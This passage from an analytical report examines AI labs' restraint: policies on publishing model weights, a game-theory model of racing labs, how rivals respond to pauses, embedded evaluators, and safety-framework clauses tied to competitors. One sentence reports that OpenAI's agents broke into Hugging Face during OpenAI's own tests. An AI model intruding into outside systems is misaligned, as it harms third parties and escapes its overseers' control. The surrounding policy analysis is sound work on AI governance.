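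Commey compares four policies: permanent control, a head start followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost none. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still be worthwhile because they discourage people who don't know how. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it came out best |
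|---|---|
| publication with safeguards | 43.6% |
| head start, then publication | 31.3% |
| permanent control | 18.3% |
| publication with minimal safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares aren't probabilities, because Commey chose which assumptions to include. Permanent control ranked first in 7.7 per cent of cases under a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3 per cent under a wider one. Its share rose from 2.5 per cent at the lowest level of casual misuse to 38.2 per cent at the highest. The ranking depends on the benefits of open access and the severity of irreversible harm at least as much as on how fast attackers find substitutes.

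The dispute between people in the field depends on the same unmeasured quantities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face did defend itself with an open model, which is one case in Delangue's favour. But it employs many AI engineers, so its experience is weak evidence of how well a hospital could defend itself.

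### Whether users lack weights or something else

Another objection is that weights matter less than either side thinks, because most people couldn't use them. Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and weights are only one part of it. A provider also needs chips, software that lets the model carry out long tasks, connections to search engines and databases, and staff to keep everything running, none of which come with published weights.

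Kimi K3 supports the argument well. With 2.8 trillion weights, it needs the 64 accelerators mentioned earlier, and Taboga finds that it was also slow and not especially cheap:

| Model | Price per million units of output text | Speed (units per second) | Cost of running the Artificial Analysis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 33 | $2,437 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 73 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 69 | $3,443 |
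| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |

Within days of announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Taboga takes this as proof that a capable model alone isn't a complete product. But Reuters reported the pause on 20 July, a week before Moonshot published the weights, when no other company could add capacity. Once the weights were public, any company with 64 suitable chips could offer the model, so publishing them partly remedied the shortage.

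Hosting companies weaken the objection for ordinary users by running open models for them. Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to many models, rose from about 0.5 trillion units of text a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 to 23 per cent, although traffic to those models grew nearly fortyfold. These figures exaggerate how far open weights have spread, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily, and the other 77 per cent includes some closed models. They still show that many people use models they could never run at home.

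A lack of hardware is even less of an obstacle for attackers. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A criminal group needs only a host that doesn't check what its customers are doing, or enough money to rent chips for a few days.

The objection is strongest for users who must run the model on their own premises and can't afford a large machine, such as a small hospital with confidential records. When Commey's model includes the delay between publication and use, immediate publication beats a head start only if defenders can use the weights sooner than attackers. A state agency with its own data centre could probably use Kimi K3 within days, whereas the hospital would have to wait for a smaller model that is equally good. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models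 small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Open models of any size were then about three months behind, so needing a small model lengthened the wait by as much as nine months.

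## Whether rivals match or exploit each kind of restraint

A rival that could supply what a lab withholds still has to decide whether to do so. It can speed up by moving people and chips to the work the lab has left undone or by launching a model early. It can instead keep to its existing plans, or hold back as well.

A rival's response affects how long a lab's restraint delays new capabilities. Suppose the leading lab pauses training for three months and its only close rival is two months behind. If the rival continues at its usual pace, the next capability arrives two months late. If the rival speeds up and saves two weeks, the delay is a month and a half. If the rival also pauses for a month, the delay is the full three months.

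A rival can gain ground during a pause just by continuing at its usual pace, so ordinary business, such as Google's Gemini 4 releases, is easy to mistake for opportunism. To show that a rival sped up, one would need to find a plan that changed after it learned of the pause.

### A race in which both sides fear the same disaster

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when competing firms would stop developing a dangerous technology. Each of two firms advances at the same steady speed until it stops, and it can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Developing the technology also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The size of the risk depends on whichever firm is further ahead, and the risk disappears only when both have stopped. A firm that stops alone therefore loses ground to its rival and still faces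 the risk of disaster.

As long as the danger is small compared with the profit from advancing, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. Once the danger is large enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. This differs from the "classic prisoner's dilemma" described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, in which each side does better by racing even when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh begin with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. If they meant it, their main problem is trusting that the others would pause too.

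Let *g* be the rate at which further progress raises a firm's profits when the two firms are level, and *λ* the rate at which disaster strikes. If each firm sees the other's decision at once, then in every equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm would want to change on its own), both stop no later than the first point where *g* has fallen to *λ*. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will have no reason to go on alone.

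Now suppose that news of a stop takes a random time to arrive, averaging 1/*ω*. Until the rival hears, the firm that stopped first loses profits while the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, stopping first isn't worth it against a rival that will keep racing until it hears, so there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. There are still other equilibria in which both firms stop.

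In the simplest version of the model, *λ* is constant and already greater than the gain from advancing. Racing for ever is then an equilibrium if *ω* is below

$$\bar\omega = \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}$$

Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. The paper's numerical example uses *r* = 0.1, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25 and *λ* = 1, which gives a threshold of 1/15. If time is measured in years, the firms can race for ever only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival. The example assumes extreme danger, with disaster expected after a year of racing, but even if *λ* is barely above *α*, the news must take more than about five years. In this model, slow news alone is unlikely to keep firms racing if each is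 sure the other would follow it in stopping.

If news travels fast, both firms are guaranteed to stop eventually, provided also that the harm a firm suffers from its rival's progress never fades to nothing and that neither this harm nor the danger grows without limit. But each firm would still rather stop second, because waiting until it has seen the other stop keeps it from being left behind. Since both are tempted to wait, they may go past the point where they would have stopped with instant news. On average, they overshoot by about the same order as the delay in the news, so faster news reduces the overshoot.

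Doubt about the rival is harder to overcome. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the other firm is of a type that will never stop, whatever it hears. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop:

| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | What the firms can do |
|---|---|
| more than 28 months | stop together on the same date, or race for ever |
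| 7 to 28 months | only race for ever |
| less than 7 months | stop, because going first is now worth the risk |

When news travels very slowly, a firm that breaks an understanding to stop together, so that it can check on its rival first, stays in danger for a long time. Somewhat faster news makes checking tempting, and the understanding collapses. Only when news is faster still does the firm that stops first see its rival's response soon enough to justify the risk. In the last row, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, though at such low trust a stop isn't certain either. If news takes a month, going first can be worthwhile once a firm sees about a 5 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Labs that think the danger is lower than in this example would need more trust.

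In the model, the danger comes from developing the technology, so the model fits restraint on training and on using a new AI system to build the next one. It fits decisions to withhold releases, methods or weights less well, because much of the danger there comes from what other people do with them.

Real labs can also restart, as OpenAI did within weeks. Being able to restart makes it less risky for a lab to stop first, but rivals also learn less from a stop that may soon end. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that the United States use this option nationally. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, the United States would resume the work as slowly as it could without losing.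 That plan limits the harm from misjudging China, although the pause would have to last long enough for China to notice and believe it.

### What a rival can see

In the model, news of a stop is always true, but real labs can't be sure that such news is accurate. Rivals could read about Anthropic's training delay in its share prospectus before the delay began, but they could not check the dates that Tech Trenches complains about.

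The prospectus also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A rival could have read this as a chance to catch up or as a sign that Anthropic was willing to accept slower progress for the sake of safety.

OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. A rival that can't see a lab's restraint will probably carry on as before, because it has nothing to respond to.

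The other restraints differ in how visible they are. Anyone can check whether a lab has published a model's weights. Rivals know about a withheld release only if the lab has announced the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They can almost never detect that a lab is withholding methods, because they can't tell which ideas are missing from a paper.

| The lab does not… | What rivals can see | Why a rival might speed up | Why a rival might hold back too |
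|---|---|---|---|
| train a larger model | an announcement they can't check | to take the lead, though a large run takes months | it fears the same disaster |
| release a finished model | the gap, if they know the model exists | to win customers quickly with a model it has ready | its own model could do the same harm |
| publish its methods | very little | seldom any reason | secrecy protects its own lead |
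| release the weights | that there is nothing to download | to win users who need a copy | it earns more from a hosted service |

Rivals can more easily match or exploit a restraint they can see. They are probably most tempted to exploit a withheld release, because a peer with a finished model can launch it within days. OpenAI did some of each in response to Mythos Preview, selling GPT-5.5 but restricting the cyber uses that had worried Anthropic.

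A lab that stops publishing its methods gains even if its rivals don't follow, so the leading labs have all had reason to become more secretive without having to trust each other to do the same. Labs have different incentives when it comes to releasing model weights. The leading American labs earn money by keeping their best models closed, whereas labs with weaker models can attract users by releasing the weights, and Chinese labs kept doing so after Meta closed its best model.

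Independent inspectors could make a training pause more visible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that began the recent debate, proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who had seen the training schedule in October could confirm in December that it had been pushed back.

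Early experience suggests that such evaluators would help, but less than Amodei's description implies. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reported a week later, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept its promise of employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. A lab that pauses has to convince its rivals, who are also the people it most wants to keep its plans from.

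### What rivals said and did in 2026

The heads of the leading labs came close to agreeing in public. After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman said he agreed with him, Elon Musk expressed support, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". More than 1,200 employees of AI companies also signed a petition asking the US government to back an international way to slow AI development. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording. The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

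Conduct changed much less. OpenAI paused part of its training in August while Meta kept going, a contrast PYMNTS drew in its headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But two weeks is hardly long enough for a company to change its training plans, so Meta was probably following its existing ones.

Inspection is the clearest case of rivals matching a restraint. In September, Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by the end of November. He also points to the September White House accord, which encouraged similar steps across the industry. thezvi has reservations about access, but the change in conduct still began at one lab and spread to another.

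Altman also said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to proceed, before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. He hoped other labs would develop their own versions, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. But he stressed that pacing doesn't mean stopping. Amodei had said much the same, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his essay.

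Amodei thinks good practice spreads partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says customers and the press can have a similar effect. thezvi finds this plausible but warns that candidates may name the practice partly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead competitors about what attracts talent.

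Competition can also lead companies to hide problems. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Customers and recruits could hardly reward Boeing for caution about a defect they didn't know of. Amodei's mechanism should therefore work best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost a company little, such as admitting evaluators. It gives much less reason to expect a rival to match a hidden and expensive pause in training.

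On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement on human control. Both companies want safeguards to come before further progress:

| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | a government agency sets capability levels that require matching safeguards | labs agree on levels, using perplexity and other tests |
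| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | none |
| Enforcement | the agency can block training or release | not specified |
| What the lab has done itself | delayed a training run and begun trying a 14-day wait | published its perplexity figures over time |

The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to Amodei, but its ideas were older. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces them to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for shared measures of progress and agreed improvements in monitoring before labs crossed each threshold. According to UA.News, Pachocki also acknowledges that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Until labs use the same method, a rival could claim to be below a threshold and the claim would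 be hard to disprove.

OpenAI's statement didn't match Anthropic's delay or its waiting period. The earlier pauses weren't matches either, because OpenAI stopped in August and September over its own security failures and resumed before Anthropic's delay began. In 2026, therefore, the labs copied each other's inspection measures and agreed in principle about pace, but each decided for itself when to stop and start.

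### Restraint that depends on rivals

Some labs' safety rules take competitors' behaviour into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an October 2025 brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined these rules. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by then, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to the risk their models would add to what competitors' models already posed.

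The clauses that let labs loosen their safeguards grew broader over time. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could consider weaker safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also press for American regulation. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, on condition that it announce any such change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind moved partly in the opposite direction. It said in February 2025 that its safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, then removed that line in September.

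Those clauses dealt mainly with safeguards, but in February 2026 Anthropic applied the same reasoning to pausing development. Its revised Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

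These rules turn the argument that "someone else will do it" into company policy, and there is a serious case for them. If a dangerous capability is already on sale elsewhere with weak safeguards, one lab's stricter safeguards may protect almost nobody while slowing it down and losing it customers. Similarly, a lab with no lead can't delay the frontier by pausing alone, and it may lose its position to a less careful rival. Fudan University summarises a proposal, based on this reasoning, for a coordinated pause that would take effect only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under verifiable conditions.

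Williams and colleagues object that a lab can seldom know whether its clause applies. The lab would have to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Labs struggle to assess the capabilities of even their own models. In 2025 Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Competitors also keep many of their safeguards secret, so a lab can easily underestimate them and lower its own by mistake.

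Whether weaker safeguards add to the total risk depends on who is using the model. Suppose three labs each receive 1,000 dangerous requests, and their safeguards block 99, 95 and 60 per cent of them. Together they let 460 through. If the two more careful labs relax their safeguards to block only 61 per cent, just above the weakest lab, the total rises to 1,180. But if everyone who made a dangerous request went to the weakest lab, 1,200 would succeed whether or not the others relaxed. The clauses are therefore easier to justify where the risk comes from determined criminals, who would look for the weakest safeguards, than where it comes from casual misuse or accidents, which increase with the number of people using a poorly protected model.

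In the first of these cases, the least careful lab has set the standard for all three. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its safeguards can fall, but OpenAI could keep that promise with safeguards only slightly better than very weak ones. Williams and colleagues warn that one defector could lead several labs to lower their safeguards at once, or that each lab could accept small increases in risk that add up. They doubt a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

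Making a pause depend on having a lead can also excuse labs from a joint pause that would work. Suppose two labs are level and the next is six months behind. Neither can delay the frontier alone, but if both stopped for three months, they would delay it by three months. Under the rule, both may continue because neither has a lead. The rule also leaves out how pausing alone can improve safety inside a lab. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and an equally capable model elsewhere would not have prevented that.

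A conditional promise can be useful if it commits a lab to stop when others do, rather than only allowing it to continue when they don't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm is more willing to go first when it believes its rival would follow. But one lab still has to go first, and Tech Trenches called Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Anthropic's November delay doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on what rivals do, although Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

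Labs that want to stop together must also consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei says some forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman says labs needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to start giving the public more assurance. The two positions are compatible if each lab decides on its own to admit auditors and publish its safety standards. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic on when either may start its next training run would carry much more legal risk without government approval.
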